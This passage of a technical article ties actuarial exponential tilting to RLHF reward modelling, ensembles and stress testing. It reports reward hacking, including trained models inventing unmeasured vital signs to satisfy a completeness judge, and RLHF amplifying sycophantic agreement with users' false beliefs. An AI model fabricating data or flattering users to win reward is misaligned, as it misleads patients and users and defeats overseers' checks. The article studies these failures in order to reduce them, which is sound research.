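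Their answer starts with a set of scores that might be the true reward. The envelope assigns each output the highest probability that tilting on any of these scores would give it. Sampling in proportion to the envelope makes the worst-case C as small as possible, because the largest ratio of the envelope to ρ is at least the average ratio under ρ, which is the sum of the envelope over all outputs. Sampling in proportion to the envelope makes all the ratios equal to that sum.

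To get a usable formula, they assume that the true reward differs from the judge's score by a correction with a limited variance and a range of at most S. The most that such a correction can do for one output is to raise it above all the others. If the policy tilted on the judge's score gives the output probability s, its envelope value is

s / (s + (1 − s) exp(−hσ)),

where σ is the largest increase that the two limits allow. The formula favours outputs that the judge-optimized policy treats as rare. If we treat the good and bad outputs in the example as two single outputs, limits just wide enough to include the true reward lead to an almost equal split.

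A developer can sample from the envelope by drawing outputs from the judge-optimized policy and accepting rarer ones more often. This takes many draws when hS is large. One small simulation averaged 240,000 draws per accepted sample. The alternative is to train a model with a bonus for rare outputs. Dandapanthula and colleagues have tested this only on problems small enough to enumerate, and they acknowledge that a developer usually cannot verify the assumption about the correction.

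Sampling from the envelope can require far fewer labels than sampling from the reference policy. Suppose K equally likely bad outputs have total probability ε under the reference policy, and each label corrects only the output it belongs to. Finding all K takes on the order of K ln K labels when sampling from the envelope and (K/ε) ln K when sampling from the reference policy. No other way of sampling needs fewer than order K ln K.

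### Invented vital signs and flattering answers

In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical visits, and Qwen3-8B judged how complete they were. The judge gave credit for documented vital signs without checking that anyone had measured them. In one visit the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note recorded a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and three other measurements, and the judge gave it 18 out of 18 points.

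GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the true rewards in place of physicians. For each condition, another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. Qwen3-4B was then trained against the revised judge. The table pools three runs, with 192 notes per condition after training.

| Source of the labelled notes | Quality after 64 updates | Three or more invented vital signs | Quality after 128 updates | Three or more invented vital signs |
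|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.589 | 15.1% | 0.563 | 19.8% |
| Judge-optimized policy | 0.680 | 0.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 2.1% | 0.658 | 1.0% |

Before training, quality was 0.651 and 1.6% of notes had three or more invented vital signs. Training raised the original judge's completeness score from 0.830 to 0.875 with labels from the reference policy and to 0.852 with labels from the envelope, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen the model trained with reference-policy labels, which was worse.

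Both sets of revised instructions warned against invented values. The instructions based on reference samples only reduced or capped the score for vital signs, while those based on envelope samples set it to zero. The size of the effect is uncertain because 26 of the 38 bad notes behind the 19.8% came from one run. An earlier version with different models and one run showed the same pattern, with 17.4% of notes affected after labelling reference samples and 0.2% after labelling envelope samples.

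The second experiment used an exact tilt. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and it could choose only between that answer and the correct one. Dandapanthula and colleagues instructed the judge to reward agreement with the user. The model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time before tilting and 37.7% at h = 4.

With 256 labels drawn from the reference policy, the error rate was still 33.5%, compared with 4.8% for labels from the judge-optimized policy and 2.1% for labels from the envelope. Labelling all 116 answers to the 58 questions took 450 draws from the envelope, 1,055 from the judge-optimized policy and more than 14,000 from the reference policy. The ratio of reference-policy draws to envelope draws was about 31, close to the predicted value of 1/ε = 32.

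In both experiments, most of the benefit came from labelling outputs that the judge scores highly, and the judge-optimized policy produces these without any reweighting. In the clinical experiment, the sampler accepted about 80% of its draws, so the envelope was close to that policy, and 17 of the 24 labelled notes were the same for both.

Reweighting matters more when some errors are larger than others. In a simulation with h = 2, the judge gave four bad outputs scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The judge-optimized policy produces the first about 400 (e⁶) times as often as the second, so its samples reveal only the largest error. Correcting that error shifts the policy to the next largest. After 64 labels, the regret was still above 3.4 with this policy and below 0.2 with the envelope. But the envelope also uses labels on rare, harmless outputs. With 17 possible outputs and four equally overrated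 bad ones, 16 labels brought no improvement.

A theoretical result also favours collecting data from the current policy. In *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards*, Nishikawa and Suzuki (2026) model tasks in which each step becomes visible only after the learner has solved the one before. The later steps occupy an exponentially small share of the reference policy's outputs. If the KL penalty is weak, learning from a fixed reference policy can reduce regret only logarithmically with the number of observations, whereas sampling from the current policy reduces it polynomially.

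### How RLHF can amplify sycophancy

In the trivia experiment, the judge favoured agreement because it was instructed to. Shapira and colleagues ask when ordinary preference training has the same effect. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief the user has stated or implied. For a given prompt, let m₁ be the average of exp(hr) over the reference policy's agreeing responses and m₀ the average over its correcting responses. Tilting multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, so sycophancy rises exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀.

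A weak tilt favors the group with the higher average reward, but a stronger tilt depends increasingly on each group's highest scores. Suppose every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while correcting responses have a reward of 3 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. Agreement then has the higher average, 1 against 0.03. If the reference policy agrees half the time, the tilted policy agrees 70% of the time at h = 1 but only 20% at h = 3. Above about h = 2.25, the few high-scoring corrections are weighted heavily enough that the tilt favors correction. A few very high scores among agreeing responses can have the opposite effect, so a test at a weak tilt may wrongly predict which group a strong tilt favors.

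Shapira and colleagues also argue that amplification is negligible if the reference policy almost never agrees with false beliefs, but this holds only for moderate tilts. In the trivia experiment, the model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and a tilt of strength 4 raised this to 37.7%.

The paper traces the reward gap to the people who compare responses. When each pair has one agreeing and one correcting response, the difference in average reward equals the average log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing one, provided the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity. This average can be negative even if annotators choose agreement most of the time. For example, if they prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs and 1% of the time in the rest, they choose it 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so correcting responses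 get the higher average reward.

The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses to prompts with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = max{0, (1/h) ln(m₁/m₀)}.

The penalty keeps the agreement rate at the reference policy's level, and among policies that meet this condition, the resulting policy has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF policy. In the example above, λ is 0.83 at h = 1 and zero at h = 3, so a developer who changes β has to recalculate λ. The penalty also requires an agreement detector, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction, but they cite 2024 experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

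A test of the amplification mechanism used 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt containing a false belief, scored by open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n selected agreeing responses more often on those prompts and less often on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its supervised starting point.

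These results support the predicted direction of change. The measured share of prompts is less certain, because the two groups of responses came from different instructions, and the reward models may have reacted to differences in tone or length.

### When the preference data do not match the reference policy

The reward gap may not reflect annotators' preferences if no single reward explains all the comparisons. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which annotators favour agreement by 0.32 in average log-odds, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward is 0.07 higher for correction. This can happen when users disagree, since their combined choices generally fit no single reward. The fitted reward is then a compromise that depends on which pairs are in the data.

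*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the resulting loss by distortion, the ratio of the best achievable average user utility to the average utility under the trained policy. That work showed that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with the Bradley–Terry temperature, a parameter for how sharply users' choices follow their utilities. (Both papers on distortion write β for this parameter, which is not the KL coefficient.)

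In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse RLHF with clipped rewards and attribute the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses in the preference data and those of the reference policy. In one representative range of KL penalties, distortion grows in proportion to the temperature times B, up to logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. If the largest ratio is 100, B is 4.6. With no mismatch, distortion grows only in proportion to the temperature, which is the best possible rate.

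This result and the advice to label outputs away from the reference policy address different errors, so they need not conflict. Oko and colleagues study the loss from fitting one reward to users who disagree. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume a single true reward and ask how to find a judge's rare mistakes with few labels. A developer who faces both problems could collect the main preference data from the reference policy and use a separate set of labels to check the outputs that the tilt makes more likely.

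### Misestimated claims distributions

A developer can calculate the reference policy's probabilities exactly but has to estimate the score, whereas an actuary usually knows the score exactly, because it is the size of the claim, and has to estimate the probabilities. If the estimated probability of one claim size is wrong by a factor c, its weight after tilting is wrong by the same factor at every h. A score error of δ multiplies the weight by exp(hδ). Bühlmann's market model is an exception because its score is the market's total loss, which the actuary also has to estimate.

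The covariance formula still applies, because an error of εu in the logarithm of the base probabilities has the same effect as an error of εu/h in the score. The Esscher premium therefore changes at the rate Cov(X, u) under the tilted distribution. Errors in the probability of large claims matter most, but ordinary claims data contain few large claims.

The earlier policy, which pays €400,000 once in a thousand cases, has an Esscher premium of about €20,700 at h = 0.00001 per euro. If the true frequency is two in a thousand, the expected claim is only €400 higher, but the correct premium is about €39,400. Even at that higher frequency, 1,000 policies have a 14% chance of going a year without a claim. In a more extreme example of the same problem, Kruse and colleagues showed that a tiny change to a lognormal model can make the expected claim infinite.

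The two fields differ mainly in how they can check for such errors. A developer can generate as many outputs from the tilted policy as the budget allows and pay experts to label them. An insurer sees large claims only as often as they occur, and simulating more of them from the claims model would repeat any error in that model.

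## Scores known only from limited data

The calculations so far mostly took the base distribution and the scores as known. In practice, an actuary estimates a premium from past claims, and a developer estimates the effect of a tilt from sampled responses. A reward model's scores are also estimates, based on a limited number of comparisons. Exponential weights make all these estimates depend heavily on a few observations.

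### Averages of exponentials

Given observed claims x₁, …, x_n, the natural estimate of M(h) is the average of exp(hx_i), and the natural estimate of the Esscher premium is

Σ x_i exp(hx_i) / Σ exp(hx_i).

The Esscher premium estimated from a sample is a weighted average of the observed claims, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. As the tilting strength h grows, the largest claim takes nearly all the weight and the estimate approaches the sample maximum. By contrast, the true premium rises toward the largest possible claim, as *Limit behavior of the Esscher premium* (2016) proves. Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette (2014), in *Convergence of large deviation estimators*, tested the estimate on 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution, for which the exact tilted mean is h. The estimate was accurate for moderate h, then levelled off at the largest draw, which averages about 3.2 for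 a sample of that size.

The exponential and Esscher premiums are both too low on average when estimated from limited data. The estimate of M(h) is right on average, but the exponential premium uses its logarithm, which is too low on average because the logarithm is concave. The Esscher premium is too low because a large claim increases the denominator of the estimate as well as the numerator.

Suppose an insurer estimates the Esscher premium using only its records of 1,000 policies, each of which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying €400,000.

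| | h = 0.00001 per euro | h = 0.00002 per euro |
|---|---|---|
| True Esscher premium | €20,700 | €299,600 |
| Estimate if the records contain no claim (37% chance) | €0 | €0 |
| Estimate with one claim (37%) | €20,700 | €299,600 |
| Estimate with two claims (18%) | €39,400 | €342,600 |
| Average estimate | €19,800 | €202,400 |
| Effective sample size with one claim | 279 | 1.8 |

The effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is an observation's weight. It is roughly the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision. At the stronger tilt, a single claim has 75% of the total weight, and the average estimate is a third too low. The effective sample size is then very low, which is a clear warning. But if the records contain no claims, all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 1,000, the highest possible value, even though the estimated premium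 is zero.

### How large a sample a tilt needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that estimating averages under one distribution from samples of another takes about exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the target from the sampled distribution. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) uses the same threshold for simulating rare events. For a normal score with standard deviation σ, a tilt of h takes about exp(h²σ²/2) samples. Moving the average by two standard deviations takes about 7 samples, three takes 90, four takes 3,000 and five takes 270,000. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the theorem fixes the exponent only to within about hσ.

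By the same rule, n draws support a tilt of up to about √(2 ln n)/σ, which is 3.7/σ for 1,000 draws. Rohwer and colleagues add that ordinary standard errors are reliable only up to half the critical strength. Between half and the full critical strength, the estimate still converges, but its errors are no longer normally distributed.

The exp(KL) rule assumes that the logarithm of the probability ratio stays close to its average under the tilted distribution. The €400,000 policy violates this assumption because the ratio takes only two very different values. At the stronger tilt the KL divergence is 4.6, so the rule gives a sample size of about 100, yet even a sample of 1,000 policies contains no claim more than a third of the time. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a different threshold for estimating the tilted probability of one particular event. If the event is a single outcome with base probability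 p, the estimate requires on the order of 1/p samples, which is 1,000 here.

A common check is to estimate the variance of the result from the same sample and stop sampling when it is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the estimated variance will probably fall below the chosen tolerance by a sample size that depends only on that tolerance, however hard the problem is. In their example, the base distribution is the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses, and the target is an exponential tilt of it with strength 0.85, which has an average of 70 heads. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small even where the actual error was large.

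They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples and requiring that average to be below a threshold such as 1%. *Computation of extremes values of time averaged observables in climate models* (2019) applies a much looser limit of 50% to a single sample. Either check can miss an outcome that the sample does not contain, and Chatterjee and Diaconis construct a case where this happens. Another example is the output from the discussion of heavy tails that scored 30 and appeared once in a million responses. In a sample of 10,000 without that output, every weight is equal and the largest share is 0.01%.

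*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses reweighted samples to predict the results of RLHF before training. The method scores responses from the reference policy and uses them to estimate the average reward and KL divergence that the exact tilt would have at each β. On a summarization task and a safety task, the estimates usually settled with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt, but needed more at small β. The paper uses 10,000 responses per prompt to plot the best possible reward at each KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to this curve, while PPO and two other training methods fell well short.

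Some of the agreement with best-of-n at the far end of the curve is automatic. A reweighted sample of 10,000 responses cannot have an average reward above its own maximum or an estimated KL divergence above ln 10,000 (about 9.2). Best-of-n with n = 10,000 also selects the highest-scoring of 10,000 responses. If the reference policy can produce better responses that are too rare to appear in such samples, the true curve is higher than the estimated one.

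### Credibility theory

An insurer may have only a few years of records for one customer. According to *Credible means are exact Bayesian for exponential families*, American actuaries in the 1920s proposed, on heuristic grounds, a credibility formula that combines the customer's own average claim with the group average. Bühlmann gave the formula a statistical basis in 1967. *Experience Rating and Credibility* sets up the problem as a table of claims by customer and year.

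Suppose each customer has an unknown expected yearly claim m, which has mean μ and variance a across the group. A customer's yearly claims vary around m with an average variance of v. After n years, the customer's average claim is x̄, and the actuary wants the linear function of x̄ that forecasts m with the smallest mean-squared error.

1. The slope of the best linear forecast is Cov(m, x̄)/Var(x̄).
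2. Yearly fluctuations are independent of m, so the covariance is a and the variance of x̄ is a + v/n.
3. The slope is therefore Z = a/(a + v/n) = n/(n + v/a), and the forecast is Zx̄ + (1 − Z)μ.

Suppose a group's average claim is €400, and each customer's claims have the same yearly variance as the policy that pays €0, €1,000 or €2,000, so v = 0.44 in thousands of euros squared. If the customers' expected claims have a standard deviation of €200, then a = 0.04 and v/a = 11. A customer whose claims averaged €1,000 over three years has Z = 3/14, so the forecast is €529. It takes 11 years of claims for the customer's own average to get half the weight in the forecast.

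*Credible means are exact Bayesian for exponential families* proves that the linear credibility formula is the exact Bayesian forecast when customers' claims distributions are exponential tilts of one another and the prior has a matching form.

The formula forecasts the expected claim, so an actuary must change it before using it for a tilted premium. *On the consistency of credibility premiums regarding Esscher principle* (Pan, Wang and Wu) shows that the classical credibility formula for the Esscher premium generally does not converge to the customer's own premium, however long the record, and proposes one that does. The classical formula is linear in the claims, so in the long run it depends only on the customer's average claim, but customers with the same average can have different tails and therefore different Esscher premiums. An actuary can instead shrink the averages of x exp(hx)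 and exp(hx) separately, then divide the first by the second. *Experience rating of risk premium for Esscher premium principle* (Zhang and Wen, 2024) gives a newer estimator for the same problem.

A developer could shrink reward scores toward the average for the prompt in the same way. If every response had the same credibility Z, this would only multiply the tilting strength by Z, because the constant added to every score cancels in normalization. When some scores have less support than others, shrinkage can also change the ranking. Suppose two responses score 3 and 2, with credibilities 0.5 and 0.9, and the prompt's average is 0. They shrink to 1.5 and 1.8, so the second response now ranks higher.

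### Bounds from the range and a few moments

Denuit's answer to scarce data is to avoid estimating the whole distribution. If an actuary knows only that a claim lies between 0 and b and has mean μ, the exponential premium is at least μ. For an upper bound, note that exp(hx) is convex, so between 0 and b it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. Averaging that line gives

exponential premium ≤ (1/h) ln(1 + (μ/b)(exp(hb) − 1)),

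with equality when the claim is always either 0 or b. Denuit derives tighter bounds from further moments by finding the distributions that make the premium as small or as large as those moments allow. For the policy that pays €0, €1,000 or €2,000, with h = ln 2 per thousand euros and a true exponential premium of €585, the bounds are as follows.

| What the actuary knows | Lower bound | Upper bound |
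|---|---|---|
| Range and mean | €400 | €678 |
| Range, mean and variance | €573 | €601 |
| Range and first three moments | €583 | €585 |

An actuary who charges the upper bound never undercharges, and overcharges by at most the gap between the bounds. Knowing that the distribution has a single peak, and where that peak is, narrows the gap further.

The method works well here because hb is only 1.4. If the policy limit were €20,000 and the mean and variance stayed the same, the upper bound would be about €14,400 using the mean alone and €10,200 using both the mean and the variance. The actuary also has to estimate the moments, and the higher moments depend on the same few large claims that make M(h) hard to estimate.

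### Lowering uncertain rewards

Credibility lowers high scores that rest on little data, but it also raises low ones that do. Reward hacking comes from scores that are too high, so some developers prefer to lower a reward whenever it is uncertain. They usually measure the uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of separately trained reward models. *RewardUQ* (2026) calls ensembles the predominant approach and lists alternatives, such as a single model that predicts both a mean and a variance.

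Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how much to lower the reward. For one response, let p be the distribution of possible rewards, such as ten reward models with equal weight. An imagined adversary replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q but pays β times the KL divergence between them. The pessimistic reward is the smallest value of

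E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p).

Finding it is the same problem as finding the optimal RLHF policy, with −r as the reward and p as the reference policy, so the earlier proof applies. The adversary's best choice is p tilted toward low rewards, with probabilities proportional to p(r) exp(−r/β), and the pessimistic reward is

−β ln E_p[exp(−r/β)].

If we treat −r as a loss, this is the exponential premium at h = 1/β with its sign reversed.

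Three common rules for combining an ensemble's scores are special cases or approximations of this formula. As β grows, the penalty for changing p keeps the adversary close to p, and the formula approaches the mean score. As β falls to zero, it approaches the minimum score. For values in between, the weak-tilt approximation gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is exact if p is normal. Coste and colleagues introduced all three rules in earlier work, where the multiple of the variance could be set freely.

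Suppose eight models give a response a score of 1 and two give it −1. The scores have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.64. The last column shows the result of an opposite formula, explained below.

| β | Pessimistic reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) | Optimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.04 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.6 | 0.98 |

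At β = 0.5, the normal approximation is not pessimistic enough, because it ignores the skew toward low scores. At β = 0.1, it is far below the lowest score that any model gave. (Hahami and colleagues divide the squared deviations by nine instead of ten, which makes the last two approximations −0.11 and −2.96.)

They still recommend the normal approximation for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small. But the variance it uses is also hard to estimate, with a relative error of about 71% for five models. The exact formula can never give a reward below the lowest score in the sample, just as an estimated premium can never exceed the largest loss in its sample. If 20% of the reward models that a developer might have trained would score a response at −1 and the rest at 1, an ensemble of five has a 33% chance of containing no model that scores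 it at −1. The pessimistic reward is then 1 at every β.

Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and the KL penalty, but note that the two serve different purposes and need not be equal. Their paper contains no experiments.

### When optimism is appropriate

Reversing both signs gives the optimistic reward, β ln E_p[exp(r/β)], which increases with uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues derive it by treating exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is "optimal", averaging it over the possible rewards, and applying Bayes' rule with the reference policy as the prior. They consider it the right choice under this model if robustness is not a concern.

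Each rule multiplies a response's reference probability by a weight. A reward model that gives the response a score of r would, on its own, give the weight exp(r/β). The optimistic rule uses the arithmetic mean of these weights, the mean score uses their geometric mean, and the pessimistic rule uses their harmonic mean. A very high score from one model can therefore make a response common under the optimistic rule, and a very low score from one model can make it rare under the pessimistic rule.

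The Bayesian argument for optimism depends on reading exp(r/β) as a probability. The usual RLHF objective is linear in the reward, so a developer who trusts p and wants the best average result should use the mean reward. Pessimism is reasonable if the developer distrusts p or cares more about avoiding bad responses than getting good ones. Distrust is often warranted because tilting favours overrated responses. Optimism is better suited to exploration, where an expert will check the responses and a wrong guess wastes only a label.

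### Errors that all the models share

None of these rules helps if the reward models all make the same mistake. If all ten give a flattering response a score of 1 when its true reward is −1, their variance is zero and every rule returns 1. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that one cannot detect such an error from the scores alone. Each score is the response's true quality plus the model's error, so raising the true quality by any amount and lowering every model's error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged.

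For J models whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of the mean score has variance

σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J.

The ensemble is therefore equivalent to only J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. With ρ = 0.5, ten models are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise this above 2. In Afrin and Shihab's measurements, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Insurers face the same limit when they pool policies exposed to the same earthquake.

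Errors that the models share matter more when the scores are used to select responses. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the response chosen by best-of-n has a score that exceeds its quality by at most √(2v ln n) on average, apart from any constant offset, where v is the variance of the mean score's error. With ρ = 0.5, adding models without limit lowers this bound by only 29%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a similar result for exact tilting. As an ensemble grows, the policy tilted on its mean score approaches the policy tilted on the average of all the reward models that the same training process could produce, so any bias in that average carries over to the policy.

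Afrin and Shihab tested six ways of combining five reward models on grade-school mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked exactly. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each method picked one. On 120 test problems, the plain mean picked a correct answer 10.0% of the time. The minimum, the uncertainty penalty and a method that weighted models by the covariance of their errors each scored 10.8%, and the best single model scored 7.5%. None of the differences from the mean was statistically reliable.

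Using five models instead of one raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), averaged over all the possible choices of model. It also substantially reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers. The test was hard for any rule, since the language model's answers were right only 3% of the time and 59% of the problems had no correct answer to pick. A separate pilot that trained a policy was too small to show whether the method helped.

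Earlier work suggests that how the models differ matters more than how many there are. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that reward models that differed before fine-tuning on preferences made better ensembles than those that diverged only during fine-tuning, although every member still shared some errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison of two designs that use fewer computing resources and are built on one shared model. Ensembles whose members had their own small trainable additions throughout the network (LoRA) resisted reward hacking better than ensembles whose members differed only in a final linear layer.

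Detecting an error shared by all the reward models in an ensemble requires an outside measure of quality, and another language model may not be a good enough one. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in the outside measure looks exactly like a shared error. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve this, because their noise cancels in the covariance between the two sets of measured errors. The two models Afrin and Shihab used as outside judges had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no exact check exists.

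## Stress tests that look for the smallest damaging change

With limited data, neither actuaries nor AI developers can be sure that their claims models or reward models are right. They can still calculate how wrong a model would have to be before the result became unacceptable. Insurers do this with a stress test that relies on exponential tilting.

### Forward tests, worst cases and reverse tests

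The term "stress test" covers three different calculations.

| Test | What the analyst chooses | What the calculation gives |
|---|---|---|
| Forward stress test | A change to an input | The resulting output |
| Worst case in a KL ball | The largest KL divergence allowed | The worst average output |
| Reverse stress test | A bad result | The smallest KL divergence that produces it |

Take the earlier policy that pays €0, €1,000 or €2,000. In a forward test, an actuary might double the chance of the largest claim from 10% to 20% and scale down the other two probabilities. The expected claim rises from €400 to €578, and the new distribution has a KL divergence of 0.044 nats from the old one. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural, as they are throughout.)

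*Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) argues that handpicked scenarios may miss dangerous possibilities or be too implausible to matter. It proposes searching for the worst case among all distributions within a fixed KL divergence of the original. Within 0.044 nats, the highest expected claim is €610, so the actuary's scenario was not the most damaging one at that distance.

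In a reverse stress test, the analyst starts by specifying an adverse condition. *Stressing Dynamic Loss Models* (Kroell, Pesenti and Jaimungal, 2023) describes the aim as finding an alternative but plausible model under which that condition holds.

Stress tests of language models are usually forward tests, which measure a model's response to changes that the researchers thought of. For example, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change to a model's inputs, such as paraphrases, noise and conflicting instructions, each at increasing severity. The four models it tested handled surface changes well, but not conflicting instructions or questions based on an impossible premise.

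### Why the same tilt solves two problems

Breuer and Csiszár explain in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (2013) that finding the worst case in a KL ball and finding the least KL change are inverse problems. Let F(b) be the smallest KL divergence that raises the expected claim to b. A ball of radius k contains a distribution with mean b only if F(b) is at most k. Because F increases as b moves above the original mean, the worst mean in the ball is the b for which F(b) = k.

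Kremer's theorem identifies the distribution that achieves F(b) as an exponential tilt, so the same tilt is the worst case in the ball. Only the equation for its strength differs. With K(h) as the logarithm of the moment generating function, the analyst solves

- hK′(h) − K(h) = k to find the worst case within radius k
- K′(h) = b to find the least change that gives a mean of b.

In the example, a radius of 0.149 and a target of €800 both lead to h = ln 2.

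The correspondence has limits. A KL ball of radius ln 10 (2.30 nats) includes the distribution that always pays €2,000, so a larger radius doesn't change the worst case. For heavy-tailed claims, Kruse and colleagues found that the worst case is infinite in every ball, so a reverse test can reach any expected claim with almost no KL divergence.

Breuer and Csiszár say that the radius "has to be chosen by hand". Pinsker's inequality can help with that choice. Within a radius of k, it limits the change in any event's probability to at most √(k/2), which is 27 percentage points for a radius of 0.149. The largest change in the example is 23 points, in the chance of no claim. *Environmental CVA with KL-Robust Wrong-Way Risk* (2026) uses the inequality to interpret the radius in a study of losses from defaulting trading partners. A reverse test needs no radius, but the analyst still has to judge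 whether the resulting divergence is small enough to worry about.

### A reverse test on simulated losses

Pesenti, Millossovich and Tsanakas (2018), in *Reverse sensitivity testing*, use the smallest change, as measured by KL divergence, to find which inputs to a risk model matter most. Their method needs only one set of simulated scenarios, such as 1,000 simulated years in which an insurer's losses exceed its reserve 20 times.

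1. **Choose the bad result.** The insurer considers a 5% chance of exceeding the reserve unacceptable. The current chance is 2%.
2. **Reweight the scenarios.** Each of the 20 bad years gets a weight of 0.05/0.02 = 2.5, and each of the others gets 0.95/0.98 = 0.97. These weights produce the 5% with the smallest possible KL divergence, 0.016 nats.
3. **Compare the inputs before and after.** Suppose a major storm occurs in 100 of the simulated years, including 15 of the bad ones. Reweighting raises the probability of a storm from 10% to 12.0%. If inflation is high in 200 years, including 5 of the bad ones, its probability rises only from 20% to 20.2%.

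The weights are those of an exponential tilt whose score is 1 in a bad year and 0 otherwise, so every bad year gets the same weight. Pesenti and colleagues note that for this kind of stress, the weights would be the same under any f-divergence, a family of distance measures that includes KL. Makam, Millossovich and Tsanakas (2026) study forward and reverse tests with other f-divergences in *Stress Testing with f-divergences*. These give different weights for other kinds of stress.

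Pesenti and colleagues rank the inputs by the rise in each input's mean, divided by the largest rise the same weights could produce. That largest rise occurs when the scenarios with the highest values of the input get the highest weights. The actual rise equals the covariance between the input and the weights. A score of 1 means the stress raises the input's mean as much as these weights can, and an input independent of the weights scores 0. In the example, storms score 0.72 and high inflation scores 0.06.

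### A published insurance example

Pesenti and colleagues test the method on an insurer with two lines of business. Inflation affects both lines, and a reinsurer covers up to 30 units of the combined loss above 380. The reinsurer may default on part of what it owes, and larger losses tend to come with larger defaults. Using 100,000 simulated scenarios, they find the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that raises the 90th percentile of the insurer's loss by 10%.

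| Input | Mean before and after | Standard deviation before and after | Sensitivity score | Score after controlling for the other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses in line 1 | 150, 156 | 35, 41 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Losses in line 2 | 200, 201 | 20, 21 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Inflation factor | 1.05, 1.05 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Share of reinsurance lost to default | 0.10, 0.14 | 0.20, 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

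The insurer's mean loss rises only from 362 to 369, but its standard deviation rises from 36 to 45. Line 1 is clearly the most important input. Default ranks second at first but falls below line 2 once the other inputs are controlled for, because much of its score comes from its correlation with large losses. The scores therefore measure association. Pesenti and colleagues warn that an input can change greatly under the stress even if changing it would have little effect on the output.

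The method can also analyse a model whose workings are hidden. Pesenti and colleagues applied it to 500,000 scenarios from a London insurer's model with 72 inputs, without access to the system that generated them. An input's weight in the portfolio only weakly predicted its sensitivity score.

Pesenti, Bettini and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario Weights for Importance Measurement (SWIM)*, turned the method into an R package. The user supplies a table of scenarios and a stress, and the package calculates the weights. In their credit example, raising the 90th percentile of losses by 20% gave sensitivity scores of 0.15, 0.82 and 0.77 to the three parts of a loan portfolio. When they repeated the stress but held the mean and upper quartile of the second part's default probability at their original values, the second part's score fell to 0.02 and the third part became the most sensitive, at 0.37.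 R's main repository, CRAN (2026), archived the package on 21 March 2026 because its maintainers had not corrected reported issues, but older versions are still available.

### From a 1% to a 5% failure rate

A developer can apply the same method to a language model. Suppose a policy's responses fail a safety check 1% of the time, and the developer would not accept a rate of 5%. For an event whose probability changes from p to q, the smallest KL divergence is

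q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With p = 0.01 and q = 0.05, this is 0.0805 − 0.0392 = 0.041 nats. The policy that achieves it multiplies the probability of each failing response by 5 and that of each passing response by 0.96. *Robust Stochastic Outperformance under Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity* (Hur, 2025) derives the same form of tilt for a score with only two values.

The tilt that raises the failure rate from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds of failure by (0.05/0.95)/(0.01/0.99) = 5.21. In RLHF, adding δ to the reward of every failing response multiplies those odds by exp(δ/β), so the required error is δ = β ln 5.21 = 1.65β. If the 1% policy is the exact tilt for the current reward, and a revised reward model scores failures 1.65β too high relative to other responses, retraining at the same β produces the 5% policy. At β = 0.1, the error is 0.165 points, or about a third of a standard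 deviation if rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Change in failure rate | Smallest KL divergence | Reward error in favour of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 0.004 | 0.70β |
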